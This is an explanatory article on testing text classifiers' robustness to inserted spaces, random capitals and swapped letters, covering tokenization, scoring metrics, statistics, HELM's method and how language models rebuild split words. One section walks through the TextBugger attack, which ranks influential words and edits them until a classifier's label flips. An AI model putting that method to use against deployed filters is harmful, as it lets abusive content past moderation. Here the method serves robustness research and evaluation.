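# Random Space Insertion, Uppercasing and Character Swaps as Tests of Text Classifier Robustness

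## What a random character perturbation test is

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and harmless forum comments. A random character perturbation test is an easy way to find out how much a classifier depends on tidy typing. The tester changes a few characters at random places in a text and checks whether the classifier still returns the same class. The changes covered here are inserting an extra space inside a word, capitalising random letters, and swapping neighbouring letters.

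Here is a short negative film review, first clean and then with each kind of change:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | The acting was awful and the plot made no sense. |
| Space inserted | The acting was aw ful and the plot made no sense. |
| Random capitals | The actIng was awFul and thE plot made no senSe. |
| Letters swapped | The acting was awufl and the plot made no sense. |

Anyone who reads English sees the same complaint four times, typed with varying care. The tester wants to know whether the classifier labels all four negative.

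A perturbation is a rule that changes a text slightly and is intended to leave its correct label unchanged, such as "swap two neighbouring letters in one word". An edit is a single change that the rule makes, such as the swap that turns "awful" into "awufl".

Ordinary accuracy figures don't show how robust a classifier is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argued that a high score can overstate how well a model will do in real use, because test sets tend to share the quirks of the training data. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 language models on sorting requests by what the user wanted. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but random typos hurt it almost nine times as much as they hurt the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact ratio may be unreliable, since it rests on 500 requests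 and one random draw of typos, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the clean scores.

### What goes in and what comes out

A text classifier takes in a string of characters. Most classifiers return more than a label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes commercial services that return a confidence score for each class. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

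Suppose a classifier gives the clean review a probability of 0.97 for negative and 0.03 for positive. If misspelling "awful" as "awufl" lowers the negative probability to 0.60, the label stays the same, because it flips only when that probability falls below 0.5. A tester who looks only at labels will therefore miss much of the change in the classifier's confidence.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, give a compact notation for the case of two classes. The classifier is a function f that maps a text x to 0 or 1, using parameters it learned in training. The perturbation is a function g that maps x to an altered text x*, with settings of its own, such as the share of letters to capitalise. In these terms the test checks whether

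f(g(x)) = f(x)

for every text x in the test set. This is the invariance assumption: an edit that leaves the correct label alone should leave the prediction alone too. Ribeiro and colleagues borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often check that two related inputs produce suitably related outputs, and they call the result an invariance test. One practical attraction is that it needs no correct labels, because the tester compares the classifier's predictions with each other. The flip side is that a classifier which calls our review positive in all four versions passes.

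The test depends on the edits being label-preserving, meaning that a human reader would still give the text the same label. This is usually a safe assumption with one or two edits per text. When Li and colleagues asked people to read texts that their attack had altered, the readers recognised 94.9% of them correctly. Some edits are harder to undo, though. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, point out that a reader can use the rest of the sentence to repair "no" where the writer meant "on", but probably can't repair a price of 10.74 that has become 1.074. Similarly, if a swap changes the score at the end of a film review from "19 out of 100" to "91 out of 100", a changed prediction is correct.

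### Tokens

Before any classifier processes a text, software splits it into tokens, the units the model takes as input. The size of these units determines how an edit changes that input.

A word-level model assigns a different number to each word in its dictionary. "Awful" has an entry, and "awufl" almost certainly doesn't. All words without an entry become the same unknown-word token, which shows that a word was there but not which one. Li and colleagues note that this makes attacks easy, because there are about 26 to the power n possible strings of n letters and a dictionary covers a tiny fraction of them, so nearly any misspelling will work.

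Subword tokenization uses a fixed vocabulary of frequent words and word pieces, keeping frequent words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. Heigold and colleagues used a common version, byte pair encoding, which builds its pieces from character sequences that often occur together. In their example, "used" is a single token, but the scrambled "uesd" becomes "u", "es" and "d". "Purchase" normally splits into "purcha" and "se", while the scrambled "pchasure" splits into "p", "cha" and "sure", the last of which looks like an unrelated word. A typo usually causes this kind of fragmentation in a subword model, where the misspelled word splits into more tokens than its normal spelling would.

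A character-level model reads one letter, space or punctuation mark at a time. It reads "awful" as five tokens and "awufl" as the same five with two swapped, so similar spellings keep similar representations. However, the model has to handle far more tokens per sentence, which takes more computing time and makes it harder to connect words that are far apart.

Byte-level models take bytes as input, the numbers from 0 to 255 that a computer uses to store text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a plain English letter takes one byte and an accented letter takes two or more. For edits to English text, using bytes is therefore nearly the same as using characters. A capital letter and its lowercase form are different bytes, just as they are different characters.

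The choice of unit also affects how much the particular misspelling matters. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) notes that a word-only classifier treats all unknown words alike, whereas a classifier built on characters or word pieces treats each new combination of letters differently. A character or word-piece model may therefore get "awufl" right and "afwul" wrong, while a word-only model handles both the same way.

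Against this background it is easy to say what each edit probes:

- An inserted space probes how far the classifier depends on word boundaries.
- Random capitals probe how far it depends on letter case.
- Swapped letters probe how far it depends on letter order.

Random uppercasing has no effect on an uncased model, which lowercases all text before processing it, so "awFul" and "awful" become identical. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) notes that lowercasing is among the most common steps of text preparation. A cased model keeps the capitals, which can help it distinguish the band name "Rolling Stones" from the ordinary words "rolling stones", but also means that random uppercasing can change its predictions.

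### Chance against search

In a random perturbation test, the tester chooses where to make edits at random, without looking at the model's output. An adversarial attack can use exactly the same edits, but it finds them by searching for changes that make a particular model fail.

In the ten-word film review, a rule that picks one word at random has a one in ten chance of picking "awful", while an attacker would target that word first. The random rule usually garbles a word like "plot" or "the" instead, which doesn't change a decent classifier's prediction.

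TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues, shows how the search works. It first ranks the words by their influence on the prediction. If the attacker has access to the model's internals, the program computes how strongly the confidence score responds to each word. Otherwise, it finds the most influential sentences and scores each word in them by how much the confidence changes when that word is removed. It then tries five edits on the top-ranked word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two adjacent inner letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the edit that most lowers the confidence in the correct class and moves on to the next word. The search stops when the label flips or when the text's meaning has drifted too far from the original. In one example, a neural network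 had rated a negative review of summer camp movies 99.8% negative. After edits to several words, including splitting "awful" into "awf ul", the network rated it 81.0% positive.

*Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020) tested two older classifiers on four datasets and found that corrupting random words lowered accuracy less than corrupting important ones. It identified the important words with LIME, a tool that estimates which words a prediction rests on. A random test therefore estimates a model's average performance under a given kind of corruption. A targeted attack comes closer to measuring the worst case, so a model that does well on the random test may still do badly under attack.

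Zhang and colleagues also chose random perturbations for practical reasons. A script can produce any number of them without access to the model's internals, so researchers can test every model in a comparison on the same altered texts. This isn't true of edits that an attacker has tailored to one model.

### A short history

Most early experiments tested tasks other than classifying whole texts. In 2017 Heigold and colleagues tested translation systems and models that label each word with its grammatical features. They swapped neighbouring letters with a probability of 10% at each position, replaced characters at the same rate, or scrambled the inside of every word. The accuracy of a character-based tagger trained on clean English fell from about 95% to about 80%. They also swapped a few neighbouring letters in a sentence about paying for a meal and gave it to Google Translate. The German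 translation left "ot" and "mneu" unchanged and rendered the accidental "no" as "not". *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) found similar damage from both artificial errors and errors people had actually made.

TextBugger followed in 2018 and used inserted spaces and swapped letters to attack classifiers. The attack succeeded on every film review that Li and colleagues tried against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services.

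Ribeiro and colleagues made the swap a routine check again in 2020 with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models one ability at a time. They ran three commercial sentiment services and the research models BERT and RoBERTa on tweets about airlines. Swapping a single character with its neighbour changed the prediction in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases for the commercial services, 5.2% for BERT and 3.8% for RoBERTa. Those are sizeable rates for one typo, given that most words in a tweet carry no sentiment. One failure came from misspelling the airline's handle as "@JeBtlue". On a different task, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, a swap changed the prediction in 18.2% of cases for BERT and 12.0% for RoBERTa.

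By the end of 2021, all three edits were available in one open library, *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), which contains 117 ways of altering text contributed by volunteers. One rule capitalises each character with a default probability of 0.1, another swaps adjacent characters, and a third adds or removes whitespace. In trials on four models, character-level changes did far more damage than changes of vocabulary. The same year, Zhang and colleagues used random capitals, stray whitespace and six other perturbations to study why a model handles some kinds of noise better than others.

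Since then testers have moved on to large language models, which can classify a text from written instructions without training on the task. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), named after the ability to read words whose inner letters are scrambled, surveys early work in which GPT-4 was the most resilient model and came close to human readers. Some models can now handle much heavier perturbation than a stray space. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%.

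Much of this newer work uses mathematics problems, which probably overstate how much typos hurt a classifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) includes both mathematics and classification. On mathematics, Qwen's score fell from around 40 to around 27 at 70% noise. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, a classification task, Qwen's score barely changed at 10% noise, and the OLMo models lost fewer than ten points even at the heaviest noise level. The same caution applies to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which letter swaps lowered GPT-4o's score from 90% to 70% on 100 mathematics problems, even though it was reasoning step by step.

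Tests from 2026 still find the problem, however. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes cost several points of accuracy even in the largest models it tested, and that commercial models lost about as much as openly available ones. It ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, so GPT-5 might do better at full effort. In the comparison of 41 models as classifiers, typos did the most harm and lowercasing all the text did no measurable harm. Random capitals could have a different effect, since "awFul" is much odder than "awful". *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tested six models on lightly and heavily altered French texts, found that heavier edits hurt both accuracy and confidence scores. Larger models lost less accuracy under heavy edits, but their confidence scores did not consistently improve with size.

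## Designing the test and scoring the result

Testers use the same procedure for inserted spaces, random capitals and swapped letters:

1. Choose the unit. Decide whether the perturbation rate counts characters or words, and which of them the rule may edit.
2. Draw the positions. A random number generator picks them, starting from a recorded number called the seed, so that anyone can repeat the draw.
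3. Apply the edits and save the altered texts.
4. Run the model on the clean and the perturbed version of every text, with the same settings.
5. Compare the two predictions for each text with each other and with the correct label.
6. Go back to step 2 with a new seed, and do this several times.

Saving the texts in step 3 matters most when comparing several models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), which compares methods of training language models, generated its misspelled texts once and tested every model on the same files.

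If the classifier is a large language model, its input contains instructions as well as the text to classify. Typos in the instructions test something other than robustness to typos in that text, so *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) put typos only in the wording of the problem and left the system prompt and answer-format markers unchanged.

One complication in step 4 is that predictions can change even when the text doesn't. Classifiers usually process texts in batches, and the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that a different padding policy changed 18.5% of the decisions that depended on a score passing a fixed threshold, but reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 changed no predicted label in 799,620 comparisons. An inserted space can add a token and so change the padding. A useful check is to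 run the clean texts twice with different padding and count how many predictions change.

### A chance per character or a number per word

The simplest sampling scheme edits each character independently with the same probability p. *IndicDetect* (2026), a test of software that detects machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, deletes each character with a probability of 0.5. This removes about half the characters, far more damage than typos would cause, but the sampling method is standard.

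A word of n letters escapes only if all n letters escape, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the rule touches the word is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.1, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one edit, and an eight-letter word has a 57% chance. The chance is 27% for "the" and 75% for "disappointing", so this scheme damages long words more often, and long words in a review often express the opinion. The formula assumes that the rule can edit any letter. A space inside a word can only go into one of n − 1 gaps, so the exponent for inserted spaces is n − 1, which lowers the five-letter figure to 34%.

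The alternative is to pick some words and make a fixed number of edits in each, usually one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) edits 10% of the words in each text. With this method, short and long words are equally likely to be picked, and the tester knows exactly how many edits each text contains.

The two schemes give very different texts at the same nominal rate, although a paper could describe both as, say, "10% noise". The negative film review shown earlier has ten words and 38 letters. Editing 10% of its words means one edit, while giving each letter a 10% chance of being edited means 3.8 edits on average, spread over about three words. The number of edits in the second scheme also varies from draw to draw.

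Other papers define the number in still other ways. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) alters 10% of the characters in each word. For a five-letter word that is half a character, so the result depends on how the program rounds. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, p is the probability that a text is perturbed at all. The *Augmenter Class* in TextAttack, a widely used library, has one setting for the share of words to change and another for the number of altered versions per text.

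*Emergent retokenization symmetry* uses a mixed scheme. It draws the number of edits at random, as if tossing a weighted coin for each token that contains a letter and counting the heads, and then makes one edit in each of that many different tokens.

When a program chooses between several kinds of edit, its settings can also differ from the actual edit rates. The typo generator in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) checks its character operations in turn against one shared random number, so their thresholds aren't independent probabilities. If a program of this kind deletes a letter when the number is below 0.02, and otherwise swaps it when the number is below 0.05, swaps happen 3% of the time, even though the swap threshold is 0.05.

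Making one edit per chosen word is probably better for comparing the three types of edit, because it keeps the number of edits the same. Editing each character with a fixed probability is closer to careless typing, where longer texts contain more errors.

### Edit distance

Edit distance measures how much the altered text differs from the original. The common version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

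| Edit | Example | Levenshtein | Damerau-Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted space | awful → aw ful | 1 | 1 |
| Changed case | awful → awFul | 1 | 1 |
| Adjacent swap | awful → awufl | 2 | 1 |

The swap counts as two edits because Levenshtein distance has no operation for it. It takes either substituting both letters or deleting the "f" and reinserting it one place later. Damerau-Levenshtein distance adds the swap of two adjacent letters as a single operation.

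Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two adjacent characters as two edits, which affects any test that matches the types of edit by distance. A budget of 4 allows four inserted spaces or four capitals but only two swaps, so swaps will look less harmful than they are. Damerau-Levenshtein distance seems fairer because it counts a swap as one edit, and a typist makes a swap in one slip.

Edit distance doesn't measure which word was changed, so "aw ful" and "pl ot" both have a distance of 1. It is also a weak predictor of whether the text keeps its meaning. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a service for generating perturbations and checks it with both edit distance and a language model that judges whether two texts mean the same. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.37, so texts with larger edit distances were only somewhat more likely to fail the meaning check.

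### Scoring a single draw

Suppose a two-class model gets 900 of 1,000 clean texts right. After perturbation, 60 texts go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, here 90 − 86 = 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues subtract clean accuracy from perturbed accuracy and call the result robustness, so in their papers a model that loses accuracy has a negative score.

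The relative drop divides the accuracy drop by clean accuracy: 4/90, or 4.4%.

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. If 80 out of 1,000 labels change, the flip rate is 8%. *Dynaboard* (2021), an online benchmarking platform, instead reports the share of predictions that stay the same, here 92%.

The confidence shift is the drop in the probability that the model gives to its original label. In the earlier "awufl" example, the probability fell from 0.97 to 0.60, a shift of 0.37. Testers usually average the shift over all texts.

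The accuracy drop and the flip rate differ by a factor of two here because repairs cancel breakages in one and add to them in the other. With b texts going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n,

accuracy drop = (b − c)/n

flip rate = (b + c)/n.

Gains and losses also cancel out in real tests. When Tran replaced words with others that people easily confuse with them, the net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but around fifty of each model's answers changed. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 classify short statements that might be abusive. Superficial edits, including case changes, stray spaces and character swaps, lowered its accuracy from 80% to 79%. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average signed change was −0.01 and the average absolute change was 0.06.

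A tool's documentation has to make clear which of the two it reports. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes an open-source library that offers random capitals and random adding and removing of whitespace. For each text it makes P perturbed versions and averages the absolute change in score:

Δs = (1/P) × Σ |s − s_i|,

where s is the score on the clean text and s_i the score on version i. For a single text in a classification task the score is 1 or 0, so the worked example comes out at 0.08. That is the flip rate. The paper's own chart of results labels the measure "performance drop", and a reader could easily take 0.08 for a loss of eight points.

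With more than two classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong label to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* counts these changes separately in an experiment that changed the language of the label descriptions but not the input text. One model changed its prediction on 760 of 1,000 texts, while its accuracy fell by 30.5 points. Of the changed predictions, 393 went from right to wrong, 88 from wrong to right, and 279 from wrong to wrong.

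### Is the drop more than chance?

The clean and perturbed results come from the same texts, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the 920 texts whose correctness stayed the same and uses only the 80 that changed. If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, a text that changed would be equally likely to go either way, and the split should be near 40 to 40. The statistic is

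(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20.

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. A common correction for small counts lowers it to 19, which does not change the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy drop is about 2.3 to 5.7 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 texts would give a much wider interval, about 1.2 to 6.8 points, because that calculation ignores the pairing.

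McNemar's test detects only a change in accuracy. If 40 predictions had changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the statistic would be zero even though 8% of predictions had flipped.

It also assumes that the texts are independent of each other. Ten perturbed versions of one review are not independent, so counting them as ten separate texts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One remedy is a bootstrap that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups, each made up of an original and its variants. Ackerman and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals this way.

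### Trouble with the relative drop

The relative drop works acceptably for a whole test set, but some researchers calculate it for each text and then average the results. Ackerman and colleagues found two problems with this. First, a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a relative drop of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so a few improvements can dominate the average. Second, the formula divides by zero if the model gets the original wrong and some perturbed version right.

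The usual fix is to leave out the undefined cases. In the worked example, this discards the 20 repaired texts and leaves 60 losses among 980 texts, so the average relative drop is 6.1% instead of 4.4%. The model looks worse because the average no longer includes the repairs.

As a replacement, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

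h = 2 arcsin √(perturbed score) − 2 arcsin √(clean score).

Cohen's h is defined for every pair of scores, and a rise and the matching fall have the same size with opposite signs. A drop from 0.8 to 0.1 gives about −1.57. In the worked example, overall accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.86, which gives −0.12. That is below the usual 0.2 threshold for even a "small" effect, so the drop isn't large, though McNemar's test leaves almost no doubt that it is real.

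The accuracy drop is still easier to explain to non-statisticians. With two classes, the reader can rebuild the whole table from the accuracy drop, the clean accuracy and the flip rate.

### The average draw and the worst draw

Using several seeds produces several perturbed versions of each text, and there are two common ways to combine the results. Averaging over the versions estimates how the model does on a typical noisy text. Worst-of-N scoring counts a text as right only if the model gets all N versions right, which suits cases where a single failure is serious, such as a filter that people can try to get past repeatedly.

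If one draw flips a text with probability q, N draws flip it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each random edit independently has probability q = 0.05 of flipping a prediction, the chance that at least one of N = 10 edits flips it is 40%. The same model can have a flip rate of 5% when averaged over draws and 40% when scored on the worst of ten. The worst-case rate grows with N and would be 14% with three draws, so worst-of-3 and worst-of-10 results aren't comparable.

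The formula holds only if the draws are independent, the flip probability q is the same on every draw, and the model always returns the same label for the same input. Applying it to a whole test set also requires every text to have the same q, which is rarely true, since a review with one decisive word is much easier to flip than a review with six insults. If 5% of the texts flip on every draw and the rest never do, the worst-of-10 flip rate is still 5%. If half the texts never flip and the other half flip 10% of the time, it is 33%. When q averages 5%, the worst-of-10 rate can be at most 40%, and testers have to measure the actual figure.

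Even the worst of many random draws is usually milder than an adversarial attack.

### How HELM scores robustness

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Its robustness score is a worst-case score. For each input, HELM takes the lowest score that the model gets on any version, and then averages over inputs:

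robustness = (1/n) × Σ_i min_j m(model(T_j(x_i)), y_i).

Here x_i is an input, y_i is its correct answer, T_j is one of the transformations, and m is the score for a single prediction, such as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. HELM always includes the original input among the versions, so robustness can't exceed accuracy.

In the worked example, with one perturbed version per text, HELM's score would be 84%, because the classifier labels 840 of the 1,000 texts correctly both before and after perturbation. Ordinary accuracy on the perturbed texts is 86%, because it also counts the 20 repaired texts. HELM's rule gives no credit for those 20, which seems reasonable, since the classifier labels them correctly only when they contain a typo.

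The score depends on which transformations the test includes. HELM's main experiments used a single combined transformation that lowercases all the text, contracts phrases such as "it is" to "it's", tries with probability 0.1 to replace each word with a common misspelling, and replaces each space with one to three spaces.

The test changes the spacing only where there is already a space between words, so it can't turn "awful" into "aw ful". Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the documentation for this part of HELM's code, agrees on the placement but describes a rule that replaces each existing space with zero to three spaces, "thus potentially merging words". That rule can turn "the plot" into "theplot", a harsher change than widening the gap, which is all the paper's description allows.

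HELM's main robustness score therefore provides little evidence of robustness to the three edits covered here. Its test removes capitals instead of adding them at random, puts no spaces inside words, and swaps letters only through listed misspellings such as "teh".

### Common faults in the design

Relying on one seed is the easiest fault to fix. If each of 500 texts flips with probability 8%, the flip rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from seed to seed, so two models a point apart could easily swap ranks. Using more seeds reduces this noise but doesn't make up for a small test set. The seeds must also differ. Tran's service uses seed zero unless the caller supplies another, so ten calls on the same text with default settings return ten identical copies.

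Many papers also leave out the rate or its unit. Ideally they would report both the intended and actual rates, because the two can differ a lot. HELM's misspelling rule is set to change 10% of words, but it changes fewer because many words have no entry in its list of misspellings.

Some edits leave the text unchanged, such as swapping the two l's in "dull" or capitalising the T in "The". Low edit rates also leave many short texts unchanged. At a 1% chance per letter, 68% of draws leave the 38-letter film review untouched. If the prediction flips in 5% of the draws that do change the text, the measured flip rate is only 1.6%. A program can compare each edited text with its original and, if they are identical, either draw again or report the share of identical pairs. For an uncased model, it should compare the texts after lowercasing them.

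If a model fails on HELM's mixture of edits, a tester cannot tell whether the lowercase, the misspellings, the spaces or some interaction between them caused the failure. The order of the edits also affects the resulting text. Tran's example turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld" by capitalising each word and then merging them, and the reverse order gives a different string. Lowercasing the text after adding random capitals removes them. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports each kind of typo separately before giving an overall average, so readers can see the effect of each. To study interactions as well, a tester can run all eight combinations of the three edits, including the clean text.

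The hardest mistake to avoid is comparing models with different clean accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 86% and another from 60% to 56%. Both lose 4 points, but the relative drops are 4.4% and 6.7%. If the task has two equally common classes, guessing scores 50%, so the first model has lost 10% of its advantage over guessing and the second has lost 40%.

A low flip rate can also come from a model whose predictions depend little on the text. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for identifying ciphers, makes this point about simple rules that look robust to changes in the encrypted content because they never use it. In the trials by Ackerman and colleagues, Flan-T5-XXL had an average signed change of zero on a set of factual questions, but it answered only 13% of them correctly to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

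*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* compared its two models only on five tasks where their clean performance was similar. Where no such tasks exist, a tester can compare the models on the texts that both classified correctly in their clean form. Accuracy on those texts starts at 100% and can only fall, so the paper should report the result as a breakage rate.

The model that scores best on clean text may not score best on perturbed text. Tran reports that, in the *Brittlebench* experiments, a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Models with nearly equal scores swap places easily, so this figure is most informative when reported with the gap between the models' scores.

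## What a changed character does to tokens and to the model

A classifier receives numbers rather than the text itself. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each token a number. For each number the model looks up a list of values, called an embedding, and all its computation starts from these lists. A typo in "terrible" gives the model different numbers, with nothing to mark them as a misspelling of that word. The tokenizer determines how many of the numbers differ.

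A word-level model replaces "terirble" with the unknown-word token. It does the same to "teRrible", unless the model is uncased, and it replaces "ter rible" with two unknown-word tokens. The model then has to classify the review from the remaining text. An inserted space can also produce real words with the wrong meaning, as when "notable" becomes "not able".

A character- or byte-level model loses much less. Uppercasing one letter changes one of the eight units in "terrible", swapping two adjacent letters changes two, and inserting a space adds a ninth and shifts the later letters by one position.

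Subword models fall in between and matter most in practice. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) call subword tokenization a near-universal step in modern language models.

### A toy tokenizer

Suppose a toy tokenizer's vocabulary contains "terrible", "ter", "ri", "ble" and each letter in both upper and lower case. It splits text by greedy longest match, starting at the left, taking the longest entry that fits, and continuing from the next letter. A space always ends a word.

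| Input | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | terrible | 1 |
| ter rible | ter, ri, ble | 3 |
| teRrible | t, e, R, ri, ble | 5 |
| terirble | ter, i, r, ble | 4 |

All three edits lose the token "terrible", the one entry that training on film reviews would have tied firmly to bad ones. Beyond that they lose different things:

- The inserted space keeps every letter in order and loses only the information that they form one word.
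- The capital also costs the piece "ter", because the only entry containing "R" is the letter itself. "R" and "r" are separate entries, so the model knows they are related only if it has learned that in training.
- The swap keeps "ter" and "ble" but breaks "ri" into two letters in the wrong order.

The token count depends on where the edit lands, so the table doesn't show that capitals generally split the word into the most tokens. Moving the edit along the word gives 3 to 5 tokens for a space, 4 or 5 for a capital and 4 to 6 for a swap. Averaged over all positions that change the word, which excludes swapping the two r's, the swap produces the most tokens, with 5.

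Real tokenizers complicate this. Byte pair encoding applies a learned list of merges instead of looking for the longest match, so its splits can differ. Many tokenizers also store the space before a word as part of the word's first token, so "ri" has different vocabulary entries at the start and in the middle of a word. With such a tokenizer, "ter rible" doesn't keep the same pieces as "terrible".

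### Why fragmentation can hurt

One reason is that the pieces also occur in other words. Busigin and Pinter gave the language model Llama2-7B the correctly spelled word "advanced" as two tokens. When the tokens were "ad" and "vanced", the model did almost as well as with the whole word and predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they were "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

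The new sequence is also rare in the model's training data. "Terrible" may appear in thousands of training reviews and "ter, i, r, ble" in none. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* describes this as the expected effect of letter swaps and keyboard slips, which break the tokenizer's learned merges and leave rare or unusual fragments.

Finally, fragmentation increases the number of tokens. If a classifier cuts its input off at a fixed length, fragmentation near the beginning of a review can push the end past that limit.

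Changing how text is split into tokens without changing its spelling lets researchers measure how much of the damage comes from fragmentation alone. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* does this, using typos as a comparison. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, the retitled revision of the invisible-character study described earlier.

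When correctly spelled problems were split into one token per character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Cutting each word in two at a random place and tokenizing the halves separately, which is roughly what inserting a space does but without the space character, lowered both models' accuracy by less than a percentage point. By contrast, Qwen3-30B got only 48.2% right when 30% of the eligible words contained typos. For large models, then, fragmentation alone seems to be a minor problem, and most of the harm comes from the letters being wrong.

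Fragmentation can hurt small models more than large ones. With one character per token, Llama3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to 69.6% on mathematics, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Many dedicated classifiers are smaller still. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) tested hate-speech classifiers with 125 million parameters, about a fifth of the size of Qwen3-0.6B. The losses on mathematics may not carry over to sorting comments, but it would be rash to assume that a small classifier can handle fragmentation because a large language model can.

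Zhuo and colleagues also found that misleading tokens can do more harm than splitting text into single characters. When they inserted the letter A after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 3.2%, much lower than when they inserted two A's. They attribute this to the tokenizer often merging a single A with its neighbours into one token, which hid the original letter. To check this, they forced every character to be its own token, and one A was then no longer worse than two.

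Their evidence on length is mixed. Putting an irrelevant story about an arcade player in front of each problem didn't make typos more harmful. With typos in 30% of words, adding the story raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 48.2% to around 60%. They conclude that longer texts don't hurt accuracy under shuffling either, but in their own results with every eligible word shuffled, accuracy fell from 40.7% without the story to about 1% with it.

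### How a model puts the word back together

Almost all the models in this section are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. To recover a split word, the model has to copy information from the earlier pieces to the position of the last one and turn the combination into something like the embedding of the whole word.

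Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether this happens. They took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token, split each at random into two to five pieces, and gave the model the 100 preceding tokens as context. At every layer, they found the vocabulary entry whose embedding was closest to the model's internal values at the last piece. They counted the word as recovered if that entry was the original word.

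By layer 15 of 32, more than 80% of the words came up correctly, and 93.2% did so in at least one layer. A repeat of the test used typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. At the best layer, about 40% of the words came up correctly, and 66% did so in at least one layer. Typos therefore roughly halved the peak recovery rate, which fits the finding that wrong letters matter more than odd splits. These figures combine swaps with deletions and insertions, and recovery might be better for swaps alone because they lose no letters.

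A classifier may still assign the right label when the recovery rate is low. The rate measures whether the exact word is readable at one position, but the label may depend only on a rough sense that something was bad.

Busigin and Pinter identified which parts of the model rebuild split words. They scored each split by how closely the model's internal values, two layers from the end, matched those for the intact word. In the highest-scoring fifth of words, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest-scoring fifth.

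They then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. "Po" plus "or" rebuilds "poor" with a score of 0.91, while "err" plus "or" rebuilds "error" with a score of only 0.48. Both end in the same piece, so the difference has to come from the earlier one. The researchers copied the second layer's attention output from a successful run into a failed one. This took the failed run 53% of the way to the successful run's word, so "err or" came out much closer to "poor".

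For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the output of the feed-forward network closed 53% of the gap. So attention passes on information about the previous piece, and the feed-forward network combines that information with the last piece.

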